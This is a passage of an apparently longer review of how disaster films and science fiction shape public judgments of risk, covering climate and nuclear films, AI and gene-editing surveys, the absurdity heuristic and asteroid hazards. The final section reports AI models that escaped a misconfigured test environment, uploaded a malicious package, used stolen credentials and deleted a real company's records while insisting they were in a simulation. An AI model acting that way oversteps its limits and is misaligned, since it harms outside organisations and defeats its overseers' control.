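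The most obvious explanation for the fall in Europe is that viewers found the plot implausible, and some certainly did. One member of a focus group in Norwich asked, "How can you freeze the world in a day?" Griffin (2017), in *Audience Reactions to Climate Change*, also found audiences sceptical about the speed and severity of the disasters in climate films. But the Norwich viewers did not dismiss the idea entirely, and after the film they rated the likelihood of the kind of sudden climate change it shows at an average of 4.34 out of 8, near the middle of the scale.

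Few Germans rejected the film outright either. 10% called it pure fiction, while 79% thought it exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis. Those who called it pure fiction were more likely than the others to think climate change improbable (34% compared with 9%), perhaps because sceptics were quicker to dismiss the film. But only 107 people called it pure fiction, and 18 of them still thought climate change very probable. At most 89 of the 247 people who abandoned that answer during the film could have come from this group, so most of the fall must have come from people who thought the film had some basis in science.

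Reusswig and colleagues suggest that these viewers were confused about what climate change would be like. They had expected slow warming that would mostly harm distant countries, but the film showed sudden cold in New York. When asked afterwards about "climate change", they may have applied their doubts about the film's version to the real thing. The researchers call this explanation speculative, but it fits what viewers said they had learned. About a third of their examples concerned ocean currents, cold or an ice age. If the explanation is right, a film can cause deflation without seeming absurd, by replacing a familiar and well-supported picture of a danger with a less probable one.

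Prior beliefs probably contributed as well. A German who had already ticked "very probable" could only stay there or move down, while more Americans had room to become convinced. But the British viewers started well below the top of their scale and still moved down, so a high starting point can't fully explain the disagreement. The most likely reason seems to be that the studies differed in whom they compared, which would produce conflicting results even if the film had affected all three audiences in the same way.

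Viewers also interpreted *The Day After* according to what they already believed. Overpeck describes two families on a television news programme, one that supported nuclear deterrence and one that supported a freeze. The first called the film propaganda, while the second hoped it would shake people out of their complacency. The families agreed on the film's message but not on whether to accept it, and neither changed its position.

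### Who volunteers, and what happens later

None of these researchers randomly assigned people to see a film. Reusswig and colleagues say they left out a control group for lack of time and money. Their viewers answered both questionnaires within a few hours, so outside news can hardly explain the change, whereas it might in a panel that lasts for weeks. But answering the same question twice may affect the second answer, especially when people know the researchers are interested in the climate.

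Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge questioned some filmgoers before *The Day After Tomorrow* and others after it. According to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), those who had seen the film wanted to spend more on reducing greenhouse gases but were less likely to understand the science. The money was imaginary, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do. The answers also don't show how probable they thought climate change was.

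The audience also depends on the film. Only 5% of the Norwich viewers said they had come out of interest in climate or environmental films, while 74% had liked the trailer. In Germany, 36% gave the climate as a reason for coming. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, studied a much more committed audience at Edinburgh screenings of *The Age of Stupid*, which combines documentary footage with a story set in a ruined world in 2055. Interest in climate change was the main reason 61% of them came, and 62% had given money in the previous year to a group that campaigned on it.

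A survey can miss an increase in concern among people who are already very concerned, because they can't choose a higher answer. Before watching *The Age of Stupid*, 82% of viewers said they were "very concerned", the highest answer available, and afterwards 83% did. Yet when Howell asked directly whether their concern had increased, 83% said it had. Some may have become more worried than the scale could show, while others may have wanted to give credit to a film whose aims they shared. Ten to fourteen weeks later, the film's effects on concern and on motivation to act had disappeared.

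It is less clear how long a change in judged probability lasts. Reusswig and colleagues telephoned some of their viewers about four weeks after the film. Of the 99 who answered the probability question each time, 48 called climate change very probable before the film, 30 straight afterwards and 33 a month later. The number who called it improbable was 7 both before and straight after the film, and 12 a month later. The fall had not reversed, but these were volunteers who had given out their telephone numbers, and the later changes involve only a few people. In Britain, Lowe and colleagues brought 11 viewers back for focus groups after a month. Several said their concern had faded as they returned to daily life.

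### What Reagan said about *The Day After*

A film could matter more by influencing one president than by influencing millions of viewers. Reagan saw *The Day After* before the public did, and Craig (2023) argues that this and other events of autumn 1983 led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". But Overpeck finds that the film had no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

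Reagan's own words support parts of both accounts. Two days after the broadcast, he said that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know" and that his policies were meant to prevent such a war. In his memoirs, he wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" and that he resolved to maintain a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. According to Overpeck, the film also helped persuade him that nobody could win a nuclear war, and he accelerated research into missile defence. He still insisted on putting new missiles in Europe because he thought they would push the Soviet Union back into negotiations.

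None of these statements gives a probability. Reagan could have made all of them whether he thought war was more likely, less likely or as likely as before. If he tried harder to prevent a war after seeing the film, that might be because war seemed more likely to him or because it seemed worse.

The film's effect also cannot be separated from that of other events that autumn. In September, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and in early November they came close to mistaking a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. Reagan's policy might have changed without the film. More examples of leaders and films would not necessarily help, since historians are less likely to record cases in which a president watched a disaster film and did not change course.

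## Science fiction and views of AI, robots and gene editing

*The Day After* was a single film shown on one night, whereas most people's idea of a robot comes from decades of films, programmes, jokes and headlines. In *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger list headlines such as "Nano Robocop threat" and note that leading scientists and policy makers often blame fiction for damaging public debate about new technologies. Researchers have mostly tested whether years of science fiction have changed people's views by comparing those who watch a lot of it with those who watch little.

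### What heavy viewers think

These comparisons draw on cultivation theory, the idea that television slowly shapes how its heaviest viewers see the real world. *Fictional scenarios, real concerns* (Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of more than 200 films, of which 60% showed science as dangerous and 35% showed it going out of control. If the theory is right, science fiction fans should think that science is dangerous.

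Eichmeier and colleagues used a winter 2016–17 survey of 1,600 American adults about human gene editing. People rated how likely gene editing was to cause four harms: unintended health problems, discrimination, more inequality, and some people having too much power over human development. They also rated how likely three benefits were, such as fixing diseases. The survey measured concern separately, with questions about whether gene editing "messes with nature", lets humans play God or involves too many unknowns to be safe.

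*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again six months later. It measured their support for developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI.

In February 2024, another 1,015 Americans said whether they supported two technologies that do not exist, and how likely it was that anyone would develop each one. The technologies were mind uploading (copying a human mind to a computer) and terraforming (making other planets fit to live on).

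The table shows the estimated gap between the most and least frequent viewers in each of these analyses, after adjusting for factors such as age, education and politics.

| Survey | Question and scale | Most frequent viewers compared with least frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Eichmeier and colleagues | Likelihood of harms from gene editing (1 to 7) | 0.35 higher |
| Eichmeier and colleagues | Likelihood of benefits from gene editing (1 to 7) | 0.74 higher |
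| Eichmeier and colleagues | Concern about gene editing (1 to 7) | No difference |
| Brewer and colleagues | Support for AI in March 2020 (0 to 4) | 0.12 higher, could be chance |
| Brewer and colleagues | Change in support for AI over six months (0 to 4) | 0.06 higher, could be chance |
| February 2024 survey | Support for mind uploading (0 to 4) | 0.93 higher |
| February 2024 survey | Likelihood that people will develop mind uploading (0 to 3) | No reliable difference |
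| February 2024 survey | Support for terraforming (0 to 4) | 0.48 higher |
| February 2024 survey | Likelihood that people will develop terraforming (0 to 3) | 0.24 higher |

The gene-editing survey is the only one of the three in which people judged how likely a technology was to do harm. Science fiction fans rated the harms as more likely, but attention to the genre accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in people's answers. Fans also rated the benefits as more likely, by about twice as much. If films worked through the affect heuristic, by giving viewers a bad feeling about gene editing, the benefits should have seemed less likely. A better explanation may be that fans expect gene editing to be powerful, and so rate both its harms and its benefits as more likely.

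Fans thought the harms more likely than other people did, but they were no more concerned. Concern would therefore have been a poor substitute for judged probability in this survey. Support would also have been a poor substitute in the 2024 survey, where frequent viewers were much more supportive of mind uploading but not reliably more confident that anyone would achieve it.

Science fiction viewers tend to like new technology. In an American survey from 2003, they were more supportive of therapeutic cloning, which uses cloned embryos as a source of cells for treatment, although religion and views on abortion mattered more. In 2022, they were more supportive of AI programs that make pictures. But Eichmeier and colleagues cite another survey that found no reliable link between watching science fiction and support for gene editing.

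### The first thing that comes to mind

Brewer and colleagues also came close to measuring fictional salience directly by asking people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Eleven percent named something from fiction, most often *The Terminator* or Skynet, the computer system that starts the war in those films. Far more (48%) gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers".

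People who watched more science fiction were more likely to name a fictional AI, but those who named one supported AI about as much as everyone else. Frequent viewers were also no more likely to describe AI as a source of uncontrollable danger. A menacing film can apparently be the first thing someone thinks of without making them more hostile to the technology. However, Brewer and colleagues did not ask people how likely they thought a disaster was.

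The average could hide opposite effects. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the analysis predicted later support of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who did not watch science fiction. Among fans, it predicted 1.77 for those who often talked about technology and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the mostly favourable news made fiction's evil machines seem exaggerated, while friends preferred to talk about those machines. The combinations of science fiction viewing with news or conversation explained less than one percentage point of the variation in support, so they should not be given much weight.

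### Why the surveys do not show cause

Frequent viewers of science fiction, like the audiences of climate films, may have differed from other people before they watched anything. Someone fascinated by genetics may have high expectations of gene editing and also enjoy *Orphan Black*, a series about clones, even if the series didn't change those expectations. Researchers can adjust for age and education, but they rarely have a good measure of how interested viewers already were in the subject.

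Questioning the same people twice lets researchers check whether viewing predicts a later change in opinion. But most of Brewer and colleagues' respondents had probably been watching films about AI for years before March 2020, so any effect could already have been present when the researchers first questioned them, as with the publicity before *The Day After*.

Broad survey questions about "science fiction" also combine works that could have opposite effects. A fan of *Star Trek*, which features a kindly android named Data, would give the same answer as a fan of the *Terminator* films, in which a machine hunts people.

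One study did ask people for estimates after they had watched science fiction. Eichmeier and colleagues report that Helena Bilandzic and Rick Busselle (2008) linked absorption in the fiction to estimates of bad outcomes of science, such as food shortages caused by genetically modified crops. Like Green and Brock's result for the murder story, this finding compares more absorbed people with less absorbed ones, not viewers with non-viewers.

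### Reminding people of killer robots

Experiments on views of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, come closer to showing that science fiction changes people's views. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using Hollywood to frighten the public.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in an experiment published in 2018 and described in Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons and half afterwards. Answering the film question first should have made any killer robots people had seen more salient to them. On average, it made no significant difference to their opposition to the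 weapons.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and the gap was wider when the film questions came first. This suggests that a reminder of science fiction affects only people who have seen a lot of it. But looking at subgroups makes it more likely that a difference will turn up by chance, and the basic gap between fans and others could have arisen for the same reasons as in any survey.

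Carpenter had tested the campaigners' language in an earlier survey, described on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva. Half of the 1,000 Americans surveyed answered questions about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots". Opposition was almost the same under both names, and Young and Carpenter later found the same. There was also no sign that the comic-book name made people take the weapons less seriously, as a reader of the blog had worried it would. The name may still have frightened some people and amused about as many others.

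These experiments measured opposition, not probability judgments. A person can be certain that a machine will never malfunction and still object to it deciding whom to kill. When Carpenter asked people for their reasons, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, writing on Duck of Minerva (2016), pointed out that people find moral attitudes hard to put into words. Their failure to mention films is therefore weak evidence that films had no influence. He also noted that someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones, whatever they think of autonomy. Even a clear effect on opposition to autonomous weapons would have been hard to interpret as a change in views about AI.

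The images themselves have little effect on support for AI in general. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested this in an experiment within the March 2020 survey, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. They showed some people a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a murderous robot from the *Avengers* films. Others saw home robots, the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, or no pictures. People also read a sentence about AI's promise, one about its dangers, both or neither.

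The pictures made no reliable difference by themselves. Support for AI was lowest (2.22 out of 4) when the film robots appeared with a warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity", and highest (2.70) when Siri and Alexa appeared with the sentence about AI's promise. Pictures may therefore reinforce a message that accompanies them, but the combined effect accounted for only about 1% of the variation in support.

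Glancing at a still picture is a weak test of the effect a two-hour film can have. Respondents had probably also seen these characters many times before, so seeing them once more may not have influenced them further.

### A film about a helpful robot

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full films, neither of which they had seen or heard of. *Robot & Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief who befriends the robot that looks after him, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about a man who says he has built a time machine. Afterwards, the students answered questions about humanoid robots that could care for the elderly, and they answered most of these questions again two weeks later.

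People who had watched the robot film said they had a much clearer idea of such robots, by 1.00 point on a 5-point scale straight after the film and 0.97 points two weeks later. But they were not reliably more willing to use one. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later, with a margin of error several times as large.

Appel and colleagues found an indirect link between the film and students' acceptance of the robots. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that they fitted their lives and principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use them. However, the researchers randomized only the films. Students who already liked robots may have answered all these questions more positively, which would produce the same links without one answer causing another.

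The gain in clarity is also less surprising because one of the statements was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and *Robot & Frank* shows a robot doing those chores. Still, the students remembered enough of the film to give similar answers two weeks later.

This result supports one step in the argument that fiction inflates probability judgments, since it shows that a film can make an unfamiliar technology easier to picture for at least two weeks. The experiments on imagination found that events can seem more likely when they are easier to picture. But Appel and colleagues did not ask how likely anything was, and their film showed a friendly robot. A film about a dangerous robot could make robots just as easy to picture but much less welcome.

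Far-fetched settings seem to limit what people take from a story. David Rapp and colleagues (2014) placed information in either everyday or fantastic stories, then quizzed readers about the real world. Readers used information from the fantastic stories in their answers, but less often than information from the everyday ones. A false claim about laboratories may therefore be less persuasive in a space opera than in a hospital drama.

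### Films that people know without seeing them

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) shows that people can be exposed to a film without watching it, although surveys and experiments usually treat them as unexposed. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had made AI an everyday tool.

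Only 15 of the students liked science fiction, but 50 mentioned it without being prompted. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another never watched the genre but knew about machine takeovers from other people and from jokes on the internet. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had referred to it during the interview.

If nearly everyone knows the story of *The Terminator*, comparing heavy and light viewers will miss much of its influence, because both groups may have absorbed the same exaggerated fear from films. The experiments have a similar problem, because people in the control groups already know what a killer robot is. The small effects in these studies are therefore good evidence that one more exposure does little, but weaker evidence that a lifetime of exposure has done little.

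In the interviews, Vicsek and Pinter also asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they thought would happen. The students described bad futures easily and in detail, often by referring to a film. Many could offer little more for the good future than smart homes and robots that do the washing-up.

Most of the students thought the bad futures unlikely, at least in the extreme form that films show, and considered the modest good futures more achievable. They would have expected the bad futures if they had judged probability only by what was easy to imagine. One student said she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* but, on reflection, did not think things would happen that way. Pachur proposed this kind of discounting for remembered causes of death.

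Few students ignored the films. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic, while most thought it exaggerated real problems. They tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. They may have been sensibly correcting for Hollywood's exaggeration, or overcorrecting so that a nearer danger seemed impossible, and the interviews can't show which. Nobody gave a numerical probability. Vicsek and Pinter also note that 60 students from one city do not represent the public.

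The students interviewed in 2024–25 relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI. They worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought chatbots that could hold a conversation made the films less far-fetched, while others thought they showed how much the films had exaggerated. Both reactions are reasons for caution about the American results from 2020, when few people had used anything more advanced than a voice assistant.

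### Warnings of AI catastrophe

People now encounter the idea of an AI catastrophe in the news as well as in films. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on the effects of such news, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not style.

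In these experiments, participants rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years, on a scale from 1 to 10, and separately rated how significant each would be. They thought existential risks, such as AI escaping human control with catastrophic results, were much less likely than present harms such as bias and misinformation, but about equally significant if they happened. Their lower concern about catastrophe therefore seems to come from judging it improbable.

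The effect of the catastrophe headlines is less clear. For existential risks, Hoes and Gilardi emphasise a rise in AI's perceived "capability" of causing them, by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But the question was how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem. Someone could think AI capable of destroying humanity and still be confident that people will prevent it. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions in the later experiments.

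On a 10-point version of the capability question, the rise was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The catastrophe headlines had no consistent effect on how likely people thought the present harms were. So there is little sign that reading about one AI danger either distracts people from others or makes every danger seem more likely.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise the public, while messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern. One of their explanations is that people avoid thinking about death. If that is right, someone could think extinction fairly likely and still ignore a campaign about it, so a weak response would not show that people consider it unlikely.

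Even direct ratings of likelihood are hard to convert into probabilities. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. A member of the public who agreed might choose 1 out of 10 because 5% is a small number, or 4 out of 10 because 5% is very high for a risk of extinction. We therefore can't tell from an average rating whether the public is above or below the researchers' figure, or whether a headline has moved people towards it.

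There is thus little direct evidence that films have made people overestimate the danger from AI. In the surveys and experiments on AI and robots, reminding people of famous machines barely changed their support or opposition, and watching a whole film changed how clearly they could picture a robot. The best evidence that science fiction fans think a technology's harms are more likely comes from research on gene editing. That link is small, may not be causal, and is weaker than the link between being a fan and expecting benefits.

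## Dismissing a risk because it sounds like science fiction

People can also judge a danger less likely because it is familiar from fiction. Someone who gives a laboratory escape a probability of 0.01% because "that only happens in films" is using the absurdity heuristic. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, describes it as the mirror image of judging by resemblance, in which an event seems less probable the less it looks like the usual course of things. The heuristic is often sensible, since nearly everything people drop falls down and they are usually right to doubt a report that something fell up.

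But helium balloons do rise, and Yudkowsky describes three situations in which the heuristic misleads. First, people may know the underlying laws. Anyone who can calculate how fast the balloon should rise ought to trust the calculation, though many find this hard until they see it happen. Second, people may have other abstract evidence but ignore it because the conclusion sounds silly. Yudkowsky's example is research finding that extra spending on medicine has no effect on health, which people reject because they know that medicine cures. Third, the world may change so much that what looks normal today is a poor guide, which Yudkowsky thinks is usually true of forecasts fifty years ahead. In 1913, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was charged with fraud for selling shares on the promise that people would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic, and his accusers called his statements "absurd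 and deliberately misleading".

Yudkowsky does not conclude that anything could happen. He says that no event of the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. One reader replied that nuclear reactions did break the 1850 version, and that physicists saved the law by counting mass as a form of energy. Another reader objected that some features of the world change much faster than others, and that there is too little research to support a general rule about fifty years.

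### How often absurd predictions come true

Yudkowsky also makes the stronger claim that over the last few centuries, people who called predictions absurd did worse than if they had said "I don't know". A reader objected that the famous surprises are a selected sample. People still talk about the sceptics who doubted aeroplanes because aeroplanes flew. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026), a review of how children judge what is possible, notes that confident critics were wrong about flying machines, radio across oceans and nuclear energy, but also that alchemists failed for centuries to turn lead into gold and that no one has built a perpetual motion machine.

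A fair test would need a list of every idea that people called absurd at some date, including those since forgotten. Neither Yudkowsky nor the critics had such a list. The reader who objected remembered a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which had come true, but it included only predictions that someone had thought worth publishing.

Another reader pointed out that the penalty for dismissing a claim depends on how confidently one dismisses it. Suppose a forecaster assigns the same probability to each of ten absurd claims, and one comes true. The forecaster's score is the product of the probabilities they gave to the ten actual results, and a higher score is better.

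| Credence given to each claim | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% ("I don't know") | 0.10% |
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.91% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% |

A forecaster who says 1% does about four times worse than one who says 10%, but nine times better than one who says "I don't know" (50%). A forecaster who says 0.1% does no better than "I don't know", and one who says 0.01% does ten times worse. So Yudkowsky's claim could be right about people who dismiss ideas with extreme confidence, if absurd ideas come true as often as this example assumes. If only one in a hundred came true, even 0.01% would be a far better forecast than 50%. Nobody knows the real figure. It seems reasonable to give a strange-sounding claim a lower probability, but strangeness alone can't justify 0.01% for a technology that is decades away.

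### When to stop investigating

Nobody has time to investigate every strange claim. Scott Alexander discussed this problem in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, after a reader criticised him for mocking Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. Alexander replied that every argument eventually rests on calling something absurd. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that Saudi builders can't work ten times more cheaply than anyone else. If he checked their earlier projects, he would still be assuming that they hadn't secretly invented better methods.

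Alexander thinks a writer can stop arguing at the first assumption that readers also accept. Laughing at a claim doesn't help when readers disagree. When he was young, a friend recommended a book that claimed to prove extrasensory perception. The sceptics he consulted only made fun of it, so he had no way to judge its studies.

Alexander offers people thinking alone what he calls parts of "a mediocre answer". They can record their predictions, and if events they rated at 1% happen a third of the time, they are dismissing too much. They can reconsider when someone they trust brings them facts, and occasionally check something they feel sure about. They can also ask why they are considering the claim at all. Nobody needs to investigate whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because there is no reason to pick that number. Neom deserves more thought because a government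 says it will spend $500 billion on it, although Alexander attributes that plan to a megalomaniac king and subjects who are afraid to disagree.

Asking why a claim came up is useful for dangers that appear in films. There is little reason to believe in a danger that only screenwriters have raised, but if virologists have raised it too, the film should not change how much weight their evidence gets. Alexander admits that this approach comes close to dismissing a claim because of its supporters' motives, a kind of argument he hates and says always fails.

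### Strangeness, entertainment and ridicule

People might think a danger that appears in science fiction is unlikely because it is unlike anything that has happened, or because it reminds them of entertainment. They might also think it unlikely because they have heard little about it, as experts who fear ridicule keep quiet. An experiment on one of these explanations provides little evidence about the others, since many dangers unlike anything that has happened have never been in a film.

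Psychologists have studied reactions to strange ideas most closely in children. In 2007, Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children whether people could do unusual things, such as keep a zebra as a pet or drink onion juice. Children aged four to six mostly said that these things could not happen in real life. Eight-year-olds accepted more of them, but still far fewer than adults did. Goulding and colleagues report that many other researchers have since found the same, including in China and Iran. When shown a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, the children generally understood that someone could pull out the red one without looking, so they were not rejecting the unusual things just because they were improbable.

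Hearing about a similar case made children more likely to accept that something unusual was possible. For example, they were more likely to say that someone could have a pet zebra if they had first heard about someone with a pet elephant. Thinking of a way it could happen did not have this effect. Six- and seven-year-olds could suggest where a person might get a peacock, such as a pet shop, and still insist that nobody could have one.

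Adults take longer to judge odd events than ordinary ones, but they accept both as possible about equally often. The research on children therefore doesn't show that adults dismiss strange dangers. It also measured judgments of possibility rather than probability, and an adult can agree that an escaped virus could kill a million people while putting the chance at 1 in 10,000.

There is a little evidence about adults' judgments of likelihood. The students who tried and failed to imagine the symptoms of an invented disease thought they were less likely to catch it. In *Perception of hypotheticality in technology-based business ideas*, people rated business ideas as less feasible when the technology behind them was more hypothetical. But those ratings were about commercial prospects rather than harm, and the more hypothetical ideas may really have been less feasible.

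The evidence that associating a risk with entertainment makes people think it less likely is even weaker. No published experiment seems to have tested whether calling a risk "science fiction" lowers the probability people assign to it. Researchers could easily test this by giving all participants the same description of a danger, telling half of them that it sounds like science fiction, and asking everyone to estimate its probability.

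The closest experiment tested a joking guide to surviving a zombie apocalypse, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published with advice that would also help in a real emergency. In *CDC's Use of Social Media and Humor in a Risk Campaign*, Fraustino and Ma (2015) randomly assigned young adults to read either the zombie guide or the same text with natural disasters in place of zombies. Those who read about zombies were less inclined to get an emergency kit or make a plan, according to an account published by the National Communication Association, a scholarly society. The experiment measured intentions to prepare, not judgments of probability.

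Two experiments by Chris Gavaler and Dan Johnson give mixed evidence on whether readers also pay less attention to anything with a science fiction setting. In the earlier experiment, people understood a story less well when it had such a setting. In the later one (Gavaler and Johnson, 2020), there was no difference in understanding, and people who read the science fiction version put more effort into working out what its world was like.

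A few of the Budapest students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed had become more positive about AI because they thought films were too negative about it. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots, but did not test this. The comic-book name "killer robots", at least, did not make Americans less opposed to autonomous weapons.

Fear of ridicule can make the public think a risk is less likely, even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose ten scientists each think a danger has a 5% probability, but only one dares to say so. People who hear only the one warning may reasonably conclude that most experts see no danger. The evidence that this happens comes mainly from scientists' and officials' accounts of their own fields. Some nanotechnology researchers distanced themselves from fiction, and astronomers who studied asteroid impacts recall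 being laughed at.

### Asteroids and the "giggle factor"

An asteroid or comet more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 100,000 years, or about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century, according to *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998). Clark Chapman is an astronomer who took part in many of the events he describes. Scientists had written about the danger as early as 1941, and by 1990 their estimates of how many such objects there were had not changed much in decades. Asteroids are a good case for studying dismissal because attention to the danger grew enormously, though the evidence about its probability had been fairly stable.

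Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, remembered "the giggle factor" from about 1993. The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) quotes him as saying, "People would laugh and say, 'Yeah, when was the last time?'" Novels such as *Lucifer's Hammer* and the film *Meteor* had already shown impacts, but people were laughing at the lack of a recent one. The last impact to do serious damage had been in a remote part of Siberia in 1908. Yeomans's account therefore suggests that people dismissed the risk more because it was unfamiliar than because it sounded like a film plot.

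Publicly worrying about asteroid impacts could be embarrassing. When Vice President Dan Quayle did so in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists made fun of him, and he was reportedly angry with the aide who had arranged the speech. But Quayle was already a favourite target, so the jokes may have had as much to do with him as with asteroids.

In 1992, NASA held a workshop at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, on how to stop an asteroid. Some participants proposed adapting missile defences, and others suggested antimatter. The organisers kept reporters out, which made the reporters more suspicious. Critics said weapons designers wanted new work now that the Cold War was over and astronomers wanted new telescopes. The supporters may have had these motives, but the danger was real, so dismissing it because of their motives would have been a mistake.

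Chapman says that NASA kept away from the subject partly because of the giggle factor and the arguments over weapons. In 1993, it printed very few copies of its reports to Congress and issued no press releases. But the official in charge also thought that asteroid searches competed with basic research, which he preferred. An earlier report, from a 1981 workshop, never appeared. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the chairman had been too busy to finish it, although some people had suspected that NASA found it too controversial.

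Most of the public can't have dismissed the impact hazard as absurd, because they had never heard of it. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) reported early studies of public opinion, and Chapman says that only 25% of Americans in Slovic's first poll knew that such a hazard existed.

In July 1994, people around the world watched a comet hit Jupiter and leave black marks as large as the Earth. Chapman thinks this turned impacts from a theoretical curiosity into a real possibility in the public's mind. The collision should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the risk to the Earth, because Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times as often. But it gave people a precedent, like the pet elephant in the experiments with children.

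Two films about impacts followed in 1998. *Deep Impact*, released in May, had fairly accurate science. *Armageddon*, released in July, had an asteroid the size of Texas. Chapman called it preposterous in almost every respect, though he thought the two films were making people take the subject more seriously. NASA announced a new office for near-Earth objects that same July, but its interest in the subject predated both films. It had already adopted a goal of finding 90% of the dangerous asteroids over a kilometre wide within ten years, and in March it had held a meeting on expanding the search. Also in March, astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, then withdrew the warning a day later. Congress held hearings after this scare, before either film came out.

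It is therefore unclear whether the films helped, but they evidently did not make the subject seem too silly to fund. The NASA committee that planned a search in the early 1990s even took its name, Spaceguard, from a story by Arthur C. Clarke. Nobody seems to have polled people on how likely they thought an impact was before and after they saw the films.

The search grew over the following years, and *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004) reported that astronomers had found more than 2,500 near-Earth asteroids. In 2013, an undetected asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring about 1,500 people and damaging over 7,000 buildings, according to BBC Science Focus' *The sky is falling*. Tests of how to deflect an asteroid took longer. In 1997, President Bill Clinton vetoed a mission that would have fired into one to make a crater. In September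 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour.

Taking the danger seriously also gave people a good reason to worry less. The Spaceguard committee calculated that if astronomers found three-quarters of the threatening objects and none was on course to hit the Earth soon, the remaining risk would be a quarter of the original. Someone who laughed at the danger in 1990 and someone who has read the survey results today might both think an impact in the next century is unlikely, but only the second has evidence for that belief.

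### AI models in other people's computers

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude AI models had broken into the real computer systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had reported nine days earlier that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident.

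In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a target machine. The instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public site from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register, so it first looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a free disposable email service instead. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of its records.

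Someone who had heard only that AI systems had escaped from a test and attacked outside computers might have thought of *The Terminator*, though the details were very different.

| | Machine uprising, as in *The Terminator* or as the Budapest students imagined it | Incidents that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To destroy or rule humanity | To complete a security exercise |
| Numbers | An army or a worldwide network | One model working alone in each run |
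| Cause | The machines turn against people | An open internet connection, and models that discounted signs that it was real |
| Harm | War, ruined cities and mass death | Break-ins, copied data and deleted records |
| Ending | People fight the machines | One model stopped after working out that its targets were real |

Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning, but no attempt by the models to coordinate with each other or hide what they had done. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After this analysis, it called the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that it went against their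 developers' intentions and standards.

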